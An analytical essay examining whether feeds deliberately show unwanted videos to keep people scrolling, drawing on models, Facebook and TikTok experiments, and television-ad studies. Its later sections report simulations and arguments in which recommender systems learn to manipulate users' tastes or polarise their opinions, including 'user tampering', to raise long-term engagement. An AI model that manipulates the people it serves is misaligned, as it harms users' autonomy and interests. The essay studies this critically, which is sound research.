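Unwanted videos could also keep people scrolling simply because a user who wants to see ten good videos has to swipe more often if the feed also contains bad ones. Similarly, a mouse that wants 20 doses of milk has to press 20 times if every press delivers a dose, but about 400 times if only one in 20 does.

A small model shows when this would work. The user leaves satisfied after K liked videos. After any unwanted video, the user gives up with probability h. A share p of the videos is liked, and their order is random. Each video therefore has a probability p of being liked and a probability (1 − p)h of making the user give up. Any other video is a dud that the user tolerates, which changes nothing. The probability that the next like comes before the user gives up is:

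s = p / (p + (1 − p)h)

The user gets all K likes with probability s^K, and gives up early with probability 1 − s^K. Since each video shown has a (1 − p)h chance of making the user give up, the expected number of videos multiplied by (1 − p)h must equal the overall probability of giving up. So:

expected videos = (1 − s^K) / ((1 − p)h)

The table gives the results for a user who wants ten good videos.

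| Feed | Chance of giving up after a dud (h) | Videos seen | Liked videos seen | Sessions that end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All liked | any | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Half liked | 2% | 18.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| Half liked | 12% | 11.3 | 5.7 | 68% |
| Half liked | 20% | 8.4 | 4.2 | 84% |

Suppose each unwanted video, or dud, has a chance h of making the user quit. If half the feed is duds, a user who wants ten good videos has a longer session on average when h is below about 15%, and a shorter one when it is above. Adding just a few duds lengthens the average session if h is below 2/(K + 1), where K is the number of good videos the user wants. That threshold is 18% for someone who wants ten good videos but only 4% for someone who wants 50, so people who would have watched a lot anyway must be much more patient for duds to help the platform.

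A user who sees more videos may not spend more time on the app. If liked videos last 20 seconds and duds take two, the tolerant user in the second row sees 80% more videos than with an all-liked feed but spends slightly less time on the app (198 seconds instead of 200). The platform could still earn more from that session if it showed an ad after every sixth video, because the user would see about three ads instead of fewer than two.

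The model omits whether the user comes back after a session. Suppose someone with an all-liked feed has a 95% chance of returning after each session, which gives an average of 20 sessions and 200 videos. With the diluted feed, the tolerant user needs about 11 sessions to see that many, so the platform loses views overall if the duds reduce the chance of returning below 91%. A drop of about four percentage points cancels an 80% gain in videos per session, and an A/B test that measured only session length would not detect it.

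The model gives absurd results if taken too literally. A user with an h of 2% sees an average of 50 videos per session when they like nothing in the feed, compared with 18 when they like half of it. Real people would surely lose patience sooner during a long run of duds. But the model does show that duds can increase scrolling just because the user keeps searching for something worth watching, without any thrill of uncertainty and without the good videos becoming more enjoyable.

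### When Facebook switched off its ranking

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off the News Feed's ranking algorithm for 0.05% of users, with results much like these. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported the results from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed to American regulators. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes much of his account.

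People whose feeds weren't ranked spent more time scrolling through the News Feed looking for something interesting. They saw more ads as a result, so Facebook earned more. They also hid 50% more posts, a direct sign that the feed contained more of what they didn't want. They saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. The researcher noted that Facebook normally shows far fewer such posts because users keep complaining about their quality.

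Other measures got worse. "Meaningful social interactions", the exchanges between friends that Facebook was trying to encourage, fell by 20%. Facebook had kept the first layer of the algorithm, which screens posts for integrity problems, but measures of bad content still rose sharply. The number of user sessions was already declining when the researcher wrote the report, while the test was still running. According to Kantrowitz, Facebook eventually gave up on the idea.

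This is the best evidence that a feed with more unwanted posts can make people scroll more. It is also evidence against the idea that Facebook wanted such a feed, because the company found that making the News Feed worse earned it more from scrolling, at least for a while, and didn't adopt the change. It may have decided this without any concern for users, since a decline in sessions is also bad for business. Techdirt suggests that revenue might eventually have fallen as annoyed users left, but nobody outside the company knows how large that effect would have been.

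Besides changing the share of unwanted posts, the experiment changed which friends, groups and pages people saw and how much harmful content reached them. A test of the slot-machine idea would have kept the good posts the same and added bad ones between them.

Another internal document, a presentation from May 2018, seems to contradict the finding about scrolling. In it, a Facebook employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever the company disables ranking, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". The two documents may rely on different measures, because people can search longer on each visit while visiting less often.

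### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

Two years later, a larger project tested unranked feeds. Academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 American election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that the change substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms and their activity there.

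According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the usual algorithm spent 73% more time each day than the average American monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the algorithmic group (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79).

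This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2018 result. Kantrowitz describes more scrolling in the News Feed but fewer sessions, while the later experiment measured total time per day. Someone who went from ten four-minute visits a day to six five-minute visits would stay longer each time, but their daily total would fall from 40 minutes to 30. Three months may also have given people more time to lose interest. The 2020 participants had agreed to be studied and used the platforms more than most people, so they may have reacted differently from users whose feeds Facebook changed in 2018.

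Switching to a chronological feed also changes more than the number of uninteresting posts people see. On Facebook, it showed them 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources but 43% fewer uncivil posts. Hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook in a separate experiment, so the loss of hostile content may explain some of the drop in time spent with the chronological feed. The 2020 experiment is still evidence that Facebook's ranking held people's attention better than a feed that wasn't based on predictions of what they wanted.

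### Ads as losing spins

Ads, which platforms insert openly, come closer to what suspicious users describe. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a desktop browser extension. After recording normal use for six weeks, the extension hid most ads for one group. For another, it replaced each ad with one Facebook had originally shown to someone else, which kept the number of ads the same but made them less suited to the user. Each group had its own comparison group.

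Without the extension, ads made up about 13% of the feed. When it cut exposure to ads by 82%, people spent 6% more time on Facebook and looked at 9% more content. This modest effect remained roughly stable over 19 weeks. If ads kept people scrolling the way losing spins keep gamblers pulling the lever, hiding them should have reduced use.

The replacement ads are even more relevant because they made the inserted items worse without increasing their number. In the long run, people who saw them spent 13% less time on the platform and looked at 13% less content. The slot-machine argument predicts the opposite if less appealing insertions make people keep looking for a reward.

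Ads are an imperfect stand-in for unwanted videos. Users can often recognise an ad at once, so it may not create the same uncertainty as a video that could turn out to be good. The experiment also changed ads only on desktop computers, and its replacement ads differed in relevance rather than in timing.

The results do show that people tolerate a lot of insertions. A nine-year Facebook experiment, cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, found that 10% more ads would reduce time spent by about 1% (an elasticity of 0.094). A platform can profit from adding ads that people don't want because each one earns money directly and drives few people away. An ordinary dull video would also drive few people away, but it earns nothing to offset that loss.

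### Recent research on surprise and scrolling

Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* (2025) describes a survey that seems to support the slot-machine comparison. Marketing professors James Roberts and Meredith David had people rate TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts for effortlessness, accuracy of recommendations and serendipity, and asked about their engagement and addictive use. TikTok scored highest on all three features. David said the combination keeps people scrolling and that effortlessness is the prerequisite.

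The survey can't show that these features cause heavier use. People who already love TikTok may rate everything about it more highly, and people who spend hours there give the system more chances to learn their tastes and surprise them. The statistical analysis linked the features to engagement and engagement to addiction, but it can't establish which came first. An experiment would have to change one feature for randomly chosen users, for example by adding an extra tap before each video, and leave the other features alone.

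Even if serendipity causes engagement, in the survey it meant content that was unexpected *but enjoyable*. That matches the feed with scores of 3 and 7, not the feeds with duds. The high score for accuracy also suggests that TikTok's appeal comes from showing people what they want.

*The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* likens endless newsfeeds to random-ratio schedules, and reports that people who use social networks for enjoyment check them more often and show more signs of problematic use. This evidence is similarly limited because the study correlated people's motives with their behaviour and did not change the feed.

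Two newer studies intervened while people were scrolling, but neither tested the effect of unwanted videos. Masood and colleagues had 68 people browse TikTok in two ten-minute sessions, one with their normal feed and one in which software secretly dropped a small fraction of the videos at random. Dropping videos quickly made the experience worse, but doing so at random leaves the share of liked videos unchanged on average. The experience may have worsened because TikTok's original order was valuable or because the software caused some disruption. *Can't Stop* (2026) tested pop-up messages that told people to take a break from short videos. It changed how the app interrupted a session, not which videos appeared or when.

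No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the timing of rewards in a feed in a way that isolates the effect of unwanted items. Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to 1 October 2026 for their review, *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*. They describe the role of intermittent reward in short-video feeds as "incompletely tested" and point out that studies often fail to separate unpredictability from novelty, video quality and the system's adaptation to the user.

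A platform could separate the effect of adding duds from the effect of making them unpredictable by testing three versions of a feed. All three would draw their good videos from the same pool. The first would show only those videos, the second would add a dud in every fifth slot, and the third would add the same number of duds at random positions. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of unpredictability, and comparing either with the first would show the effect of adding duds. The platform would have to stop the ranking system from reacting to skips during the test, and record both session length and return visits over several weeks.

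## Boredom, contrast and the order of items

The slot-machine comparison is about how long people keep swiping while they wait for a good video. An unwanted video might also change how they respond to the good one, and there are three ways this could happen.

*Satiation* means that a person enjoys one kind of item less as they consume more of it in a short time. A user enjoys the fifth pancake recipe in a row less than the first, and a video about something else gives them a break. *Contrast* means that an item seems better because the one before it was worse. *Tenderising*, as before, means that a bad item makes the user more responsive to the next one, though this is an informal idea and not an established effect in psychology.

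Satiation, contrast and tenderising all predict that a cooking video will do better after a bad football video than after another cooking video. Under satiation, the football video helps because it isn't about cooking, so a good football video would help just as much. Under contrast or tenderising, it helps because it is bad. Satiation therefore gives a platform a reason to vary the feed, while the other two might give it a reason to choose bad videos over good ones.

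### Why filler can pay for itself

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a video of a user's favourite kind is worth 10 to them when fresh but only 4 right after another of the same kind, and that one video of any other kind restores the full value. After the first video, a feed of only favourites is worth 4 per video. A feed that alternates favourites with filler worth f averages (10 + f)/2 per video.

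| Feed | Average value per video |
|---|---|
| Favourites only | 4 |
| Favourites alternating with mildly disliked filler (−2) | 4 |
| Favourites alternating with dull filler (3) | 6.5 |
| Favourites alternating with an equally good video on another topic (10) | 10 |

Filler worth −2 leaves the total value of the session unchanged. The user would rather not have seen any of it, but deleting it would reduce the value of each favourite by as much as the deletion gained. Filler less unpleasant than that improves the session.

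A greedy system would never show the dull filler. At each step it would compare a stale favourite worth 4 with filler worth 3 and choose the favourite. A system that looks ahead would accept the small loss to get a fresh favourite next. If it gives the next video a fraction g of the weight it gives the current one, filler is the better choice when:

3 + 10g > 4 + 4g, so g > 1/6

Engineers have built recommenders that look ahead in this way. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, describe one for product feeds, developed partly at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. It receives rewards when users click, scroll further or come back sooner, and it values each item by the immediate reward plus a discounted sum of the rewards that follow. If past records show that people scroll further after a change of subject,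 such a system can learn to change the subject without being programmed to insert filler, even when another item would bring a higher immediate reward.

So a platform might realistically pass over the video a user would like most right now in order to raise engagement, which is close to what suspicious users describe. But a platform should aim for the last row of the table, and with millions of videos available, it would rarely need to settle for filler that the user dislikes. Zou and colleagues list both redundant and uninteresting items among the things that drive people away.

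Satiation could still add unwanted videos indirectly. A platform usually has more data on a person's main interest than on their second or tenth, so its predictions should be worse whenever it changes the subject. For example, when it gives a cooking fan a break from cooking, it may show them a poorly chosen football video.

### When interest recovers with rest

The bandit methods described earlier assume that each topic's like rate stays the same. In a *recovering-reward* model, showing a topic lowers its like rate, and resting it lets the rate recover. The best policy is to rotate topics, which requires estimating both how much the user likes each topic and how quickly its like rate recovers. Unlike exploration, this rotation doesn't fade as the system collects more data on a user, so a platform with perfect information about the user's tastes would still show other topics between recipes.

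Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, apply the same idea to a person's interest in a whole platform. They ask why a company that wants engagement would ever tell people to take a break. Their model tracks how often the user turns to the platform (λ) and how much interest they have left (z, between 0 and 1):

dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here p is the share of occasions on which the platform suggests a break instead of an item. The habit fades at rate α, and recommendations strengthen it at a rate that depends on β and on the remaining interest. Interest recovers at a rate set by γ, and use depletes it at a rate set by δ. Ecologists use equations of this form for predators and prey, where predators that eat too many prey soon run short of food.

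Setting both rates of change to zero gives the level at which use settles:

λ = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × [1 − α/(β(1 − p))]

If β is four times α, and γ and δ are equal, people turn to the platform a third more often when it suggests a break half the time (λ rises from 0.75 to 1). But they receive an item on only half of those visits, so the number of items they consume falls from 0.75 to 0.5. In these equations, breaks can raise the number of visits (if β is more than twice α) but never the number of items, so whether a break raises engagement depends on which of the two the company counts.

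An unwanted video is also a poor substitute for a break, because the user has to watch at least part of it. Suppose the platform replaced the breaks with videos that were worthless to the user but used up as much interest as good ones. With the same numbers, λ would fall to 0.5, and only half of what people saw would be good. In a model like this, unwanted videos help only if they let interest recover, as a break does.

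Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users whose behaviour they generated from real datasets. Their results show what would happen if interest ran down and recovered roughly as they assumed. Experiments on people are needed to test whether interruptions restore enjoyment.

### Do advertisements make television better?

The most direct experiments used television. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, proposed that people enjoy a programme less as it goes on, and that advertisements partly restore their enjoyment. They reasoned that people regain sensitivity to something after going without it for a while, and that a new stimulus can have the same effect as a rest. The table shows the average ratings from their six experiments. Higher numbers are better, but the scales differ between experiments.

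| Programme | Interruption | Rating with interruption | Rating without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode of the sitcom *Taxi* (87 people) | The original ads | 0.92 | −0.90 |
| Animated sword fight (102 people) | One ad, as likeable as the film | 5.38 | 4.47 |
| Documentary about ducks (140 people) | Two ads | 4.13 | 3.54 |
| Documentaries about bison and deserts (132 people) | Each interrupted the other | 5.20 | 4.62 |
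| Sword fight, viewers aged 35 or under | One less likeable ad | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Sword fight, viewers over 35 | The same ad | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Bollywood dance that people tired of | Two ads | 5.35 | 3.41 |
| Bollywood dance that people didn't tire of | Two ads | 5.15 | 5.38 |

The sitcom viewers rated *Taxi* against a similar programme, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 to 5. The two groups' ratings differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation. A separate group read a description of the experiment and predicted the opposite result. If this group was typical, people can dislike every interruption and still be wrong about how interruptions affect their enjoyment of the programme as a whole.

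The ads were worse than *Taxi*, so contrast could explain that result. The second experiment tested this with an ad that other students had liked at least as much as the film. That should have removed the contrast, but viewers still rated the interrupted film higher, by about half a standard deviation. In the duck experiment, everyone saw the same two ads, either during the documentary or before and after it. Viewers who watched without interruption enjoyed the second half less than the first (3.53 compared with 4.06), while the interrupted group's ratings hardly fell.

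The experiment with the bison and desert documentaries is the closest to a feed. Half the viewers watched one film and then the other, and the rest watched the first half of each followed by the second half of each. The alternating version scored about a third of a standard deviation higher, even though the material was the same and nothing bad separated the good parts. We would expect this result from satiation. It would justify a rule that feeds vary their content, but it gives no reason to add unwanted videos.

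The samples were small for this kind of claim. With about 50 people per group, an experiment is likely to detect an effect only if it is larger than half a standard deviation. The results of the two documentary experiments barely reached statistical significance, as did some of the comparisons that tested the explanation.

A much larger replication failed. FORRT's *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, an entry in a public database of replications, reports that Leahy and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference between interrupted and uninterrupted viewing among 380 people. After they recruited more people and analyzed 1,125, they found a significant difference in the opposite direction. The entry doesn't specify which of the six experiments they repeated, so the others may still replicate. But a study of that size should have detected an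 effect a third as large as those in the first two experiments, so the result is a strong reason not to rely on the claim that ads improve television.

Despite the failure, there is separate evidence that people tire of things they like. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier research in which enjoyment of favourite ice cream and well-liked songs declined with repetition. It remains doubtful whether an interruption that people dislike restores more enjoyment than it takes away.

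Even if the original findings were correct, they would apply only loosely to a feed. The participants watched one continuous programme, whereas a feed changes subject every few seconds. Ads made no difference to enjoyment of the faster-paced Bollywood dance, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that complex modern programmes may gain little from interruptions or even suffer from them. A video skipped after a second allows almost no time for recovery, although its novelty might still help. The experiments also measured how much people enjoyed a programme, not how long they would have chosen to watch.

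### What contrast and tenderising would have to do

The second television experiment suggests that an interruption can help even without contrast. Contrast could still have an effect in feeds, but it would have to be very strong to justify giving a slot to an item people dislike.

In a simple example, good videos are worth 6, duds are worth 0, and the user doesn't tire of the good ones. When a video follows a worse one, contrast raises its value by c times the gap between them, so a good video after a dud is worth 6 + 6c. Alternating the two gives an average of 3 + 3c, compared with 6 for good videos alone. Including duds therefore raises the average only if c is greater than 1, meaning that each dud more than doubles the enjoyment of the next video.

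That calculation also ignores the reverse effect, in which a dud seems even worse after something good. If the two effects are equally strong, contrast adds nothing over a long session. The boost from a dud could be smaller if it lasted longer. If each dud improved the next five videos, a boost of just over 20% to each would be enough. So a platform might conceivably gain from an occasional dud, but constant alternation is the least efficient way to exploit contrast.

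Tenderising instead predicts that users will be more likely to watch, like or click on the next video, even if they rate it no higher than usual. The effect should appear for mediocre videos as well as good ones, and on topics the user hasn't seen recently, where satiation can't explain it. It should also be stronger when the previous video was duller or more unpleasant, at least until the user leaves.

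Activity records could make it look as though a bad video increases interest in the next one, even when it doesn't. Suppose half of all users are patient and watch 60% of the next video on average, while the other half are restless and watch 20%. After a good video everyone stays, so the average is 40%. After a bad one, half of the restless users close the app. Patient users now make up two thirds of those remaining, and the average rises to about 47%, although nobody watches more than they would have after a good video. A fair comparison has to count the people who left as having watched none of the next video, which lowers the average to 35%.

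### What happened when software removed videos at random

Masood and colleagues did alter the order of a real feed. In their experiment with 68 TikTok users, mentioned earlier, each person had two ten-minute sessions in random order, and a browser extension removed random videos from one of them. Afterwards, people rated how engaging each session had been on a scale from 1 to 7.

The analysis covers the 55 people who took part online.

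| Share of videos removed | People | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 4.90 | 4.95 |
| 30% | 34 | 5.26 | 4.79 |

The fall in the second row is statistically significant. The average rating fell by 0.47 points, a total of about 16 points across 34 people. The test result implies that everyone whose two ratings differed preferred the normal feed, so at most 16 people rated the two sessions differently and the other 18 or more gave both the same score.

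Removing 5% of the videos had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence that small changes are harmless. Judging by the statistics, only about three of the 21 people rated the two sessions differently. Each person saw roughly 31 videos per session, so the extension would have removed only one or two.

Masood and colleagues suggest that TikTok deliberately orders videos, for example by keeping similar ones apart, and that removing 30% of them disrupts that order. But if disliked videos help keep people scrolling, the extension may instead have removed some of the bad videos that made the others seem good.

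The experiment can't support that explanation because removing videos at random doesn't change how often, on average, the user sees a bad one.

Ratings could also fall in a feed with no bad videos at all. Imagine one that alternates cooking and football, where each video is worth 10 unless it follows another on the same topic, in which case it is worth 4. Every video in the original feed is worth 10. Removing 30% at random brings some cooking videos together and some football videos together, so that about 23% of the remaining videos follow one on the same topic:

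10 − 0.23 × 6 ≈ 8.6

With 5% removed, the average falls only to 9.7. Like the experiment, this simple satiation model therefore shows a noticeable loss in one case and a slight loss in the other, even though the user likes every video when it is fresh.

Other explanations don't involve order. The extension may have made the page less smooth to use, and TikTok received no reactions to the hidden videos, so it may have had less information for choosing the next ones. Participants also used TikTok in a web browser on Mac computers, which some found unfamiliar, though that affected both sessions. Since every session lasted ten minutes, the ratings can't show whether people would have used either feed for longer.

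### An experiment that could tell

To find out whether disliked videos do the work, researchers would have to remove those videos in particular and put something in their place. Simply deleting them would bring the remaining videos closer together and could increase satiation. A good test would randomly assign users to one of four feeds:

1. The normal feed.
2. A feed that replaces each video the user will probably dislike with a neutral one, which they would neither skip at once nor especially enjoy.
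3. A feed that replaces each of those videos with a different one the user will probably dislike.
4. A feed that replaces each of them with one the user will probably like.

The replacements should be about as long as the originals and on a different topic from the videos on either side. The third feed tests for the effect of disruption, because it changes as many videos as the second without reducing the number of disliked ones. If people used the second feed less than the third, disliked videos would be increasing use in some way that neutral ones don't.

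The response to the video straight after each replacement would help to identify the reason.

| Effect | Next video after a neutral replacement, compared with a disliked one | Next video after a liked replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | No change, because both give a rest from the topic | No change |
| Contrast | Lower rating | Lower still |
| Tenderising | Less watching, liking or clicking, even if the rating is the same | Less again |

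Researchers would need to measure enjoyment and use separately, with ratings after some sessions and records of time spent and return visits over several weeks. If replacing disliked videos made people happier but led them to use the app less, the result would support the popular suspicion much better than any experiment so far. If it increased both enjoyment and use, the unwanted videos would be reducing engagement. Asking for a rating after every video would interrupt the feed, so researchers should ask about only a small random sample.

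A platform could run this test with its own predictions. Outsiders could use a browser extension, as the researchers who swapped ads on Facebook did, but they would have to guess which videos each person would dislike. The model that Masood and colleagues trained to predict early skips was right only about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, about three in ten of the replaced videos would be ones the user would have watched, which would blur the difference between the feeds. Researchers could reduce this problem by replacing only the videos the model was most confident the user would skip.

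The test would also need many more people than Masood's experiment. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two feeds requires about 390 people per feed, or nearly 1,600 for all four.

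## Changing what people like so that they engage more later

Satiation, contrast and tenderising would all act within a few videos. An unwanted video could also increase engagement much later through *preference shaping*, which means changing a person's tastes rather than finding out what they already are. A platform would have a reason to show unwelcome videos if they led the user towards tastes that kept them watching for longer.

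### When poor engagement now is worth accepting

Changing what people like is useful to a ranking system only if the system is designed to increase later engagement. A *single-step* system scores each video by the reaction it predicts to that video alone. A *long-horizon* system chooses videos to maximise engagement over a sequence. Engineers usually build long-horizon systems with *reinforcement learning*, in which the system receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its choices to raise the total reward over many steps.

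Take a user whose current tastes lead them to watch five minutes of each video. Three videos of another kind would hold them for only one minute each, but would leave them with new tastes that yield eight minutes per video. (These figures are invented.) Over N videos, the totals are:

without shaping = 5N

with shaping = 3 × 1 + 8(N − 3) = 8N − 21

| Videos counted | Minutes without shaping | Minutes with shaping |
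|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 20 | 100 | 139 |
| 100 | 500 | 779 |

Shaping pays only over more than seven videos. A single-step system compares five minutes with one and never shows the first unwelcome video. Many long-horizon systems have no fixed cut-off, and instead give each video a fraction g of the weight of the one before. In an endless sequence, shaping then pays if:

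1 + 7g³ > 5, so g > 0.83

Real tastes probably take more than three videos to change. If changing them took 300, with everything else the same, the break-even point would be 700 videos, or about two days of viewing for the average TikTok user in the donated records described earlier. A system would need a g above roughly 0.998, but it wouldn't have to plan years ahead.

However, this gain depends heavily on users staying and on their tastes changing. If each unwelcome video has a 10% chance of driving the user away for good, shaping increases total engagement only over 18 videos or more, and if the chance is above about 14.5%, it never does. If the three videos change the tastes of only one user in ten, the break-even point rises from seven videos to 43.

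The system also gains nothing from the videos being unwelcome. If four videos that held the user for four minutes each would lead to the same new tastes, the total would be 8N − 16, which is better than 8N − 21. A good planner would choose more pleasant videos whenever they had the same effect. It would also stop showing unwelcome videos once the user's tastes had changed, so shaping would produce a run of unwelcome videos followed by a long run of welcome ones. It would produce the endless alternation that users describe only if their tastes kept drifting back.

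### Russell's argument about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a well-known version of this worry in his book *Human Compatible*. He argues that the solution for an algorithm that maximises clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like to click on. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes the central passage.

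Predictability is valuable even if the user doesn't come to like anything more. For example, if the user who wanted only cooking on some evenings and only football on others lost all interest in football, the system would never guess wrong, even though the user liked cooking no more than before.

People can also become more predictable without any change in taste. Someone who discovers a channel they would always have enjoyed will probably click on its next video, which makes that click easy to predict. Russell argues that a sufficiently capable optimiser would have an incentive to change people's tastes. His argument doesn't establish whether any deployed system has found a way to do so, or whether that would involve showing people videos they dislike.

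### Systems that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study a broader version of the problem. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A recommender can cause this by changing its users' interests or by changing who its users are. For example, if a feed annoys the people whose clicks are hard to predict and they leave, its predictions become more accurate even though nobody's tastes have changed.

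A single-step learner normally passes up such gains because it gets no credit for later effects. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive *hidden* when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. They used a simple game to test whether a change in training could reveal it. In each round, the learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs half a point immediately but adds a full point to the next round. Constant cooperation earns half a point more per round than constant defection (0 versus −0.5), but a learner that counts only the current reward should always defect.

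Ordinary single-step learners nearly always did. The team then added *population-based training*, an outer process that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, partly because those that happened to cooperate scored better over several rounds and the outer process copied them. None had planned ahead.

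A/B tests work similarly if the company keeps whichever feed brings people back most often. A ranking system that looks only one video ahead could in principle win such a test because it shapes tastes. A/B tests probably favor such systems much less strongly than the game does, since a company compares far fewer versions and has to detect small differences in noisy data.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that putting a topic at the top of the page always makes the user more interested in it, and that people visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. Interests therefore had to shift whatever the recommender did, as the team acknowledges, but they shifted faster and further when recommenders were trained with the outer process. Those recommenders also became accurate sooner. The extra change in interests appeared only with recommenders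 more than 60% accurate.

In a simulated world like that, repetition makes people more interested in any topic, so no topic stays unwelcome. A simulation that included satiation, where people tire of repeated topics, could give a very different result.

### Learning to show people posts they reject

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) presents the simulation closest to the popular suspicion. They define *user tampering* as a system manipulating people's opinions through its recommendations to raise long-term engagement.

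Their system recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click and gives future clicks almost the same weight as present ones (g = 0.999). A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The crucial assumption is that each right-wing post multiplies this user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than one, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change.

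The system learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it identified the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. Then it switched to left-wing posts, which drew extra clicks. It did the reverse for right-wing users and showed centrists posts that suited them throughout.

All this follows from the assumed reaction. Say that each opposing post raises the chance of a click on the user's own side by a tenth. Seven such posts are enough to lift a strongly left-wing user from 40% to the 75% ceiling, and the expected number of clicks is:

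7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 ≈ 18

Showing only left-wing posts would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. But if each opposing post raises the chance of a click by only a fiftieth, showing even one loses more clicks than it gains, so a system with the same objective would have no reason to try to change what people like.

Kasirzadeh and Evans based the reaction on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more polarised. That finding gives some support for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that people with firmer views click on more posts, let alone enough more to make up for the clicks lost in the meantime.

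Even in this favourable setting, tampering gained few extra clicks. A crude strategy earned about as many by choosing sources at random for the first third of the sequence, then sticking with the one that had done best. It would also have polarised some users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a less harmful one was nearly as good.

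### Estimating how a new feed would change its users

Platforms could look for unwanted shifts before they release a new ranking system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Collect records of the options that users saw and the ones they chose.
2. Train a model on those records to infer each user's tastes and predict how they will change.
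3. Use the model to simulate the same users with the new system.
4. Compare the resulting tastes with two reference points: the tastes people started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

The comparison measures how much a user would have valued the chosen items given their earlier preferences, and given the preferences they would have developed under a random feed. If they would have disliked the videos in both cases, the score is low, however engrossed they are now.

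Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They assumed that people drift towards tastes that are convenient, given what they expect the feed to offer, and that people with some tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can satisfy them more reliably. This builds Russell's premise into the simulation, because a system gains engagement by moving users towards those more predictable tastes.

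| System | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the single-step one, but the value of what users chose was slightly negative when judged by their original tastes. The single-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. So looking only one step ahead removes the incentive to plan a change in tastes, but the feed can still change them as a side effect.

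The penalty prevented most of the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the single-step system's level. That would be a substantial loss for a company that depends on advertising.

The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people. They say that not every real setting will be like this, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Their method worked fairly well when it had to infer tastes from behaviour. It overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score (8.91 instead of 6.33) but still ranked that system below the penalised one. With real users, researchers wouldn't know the true tastes needed to check such estimates. A random feed also isn't a neutral reference point, since it would influence people too.

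### What experiments on people show

The simulations show what would follow if people's tastes changed in particular ways. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has criticised how readily people assume that real recommenders cause harm. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon blamed systems optimised for clicks and time spent for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. Shah replied in the comments that they offered hardly any evidence. Two of their four sources were news articles, a third studied what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was about phones, so its findings might equally be due to email. He wasn't convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem. One of the two later agreed that the evidence for specific harms was weak, and they added a note saying so in 2021.

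Shah and the same author also disagreed about planning. The author argued that recommenders built with reinforcement learning can carry out complex, novel sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah thought most such systems are better seen as repeating what has worked in the past, with possible exceptions among the largest, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero. If Shah is right, a recommender is unlikely to carry out an elaborate plan to change one particular person. But by repeating what worked, it could still use a simple trick that succeeds with millions of similar users, like the strategy in the tampering simulation.

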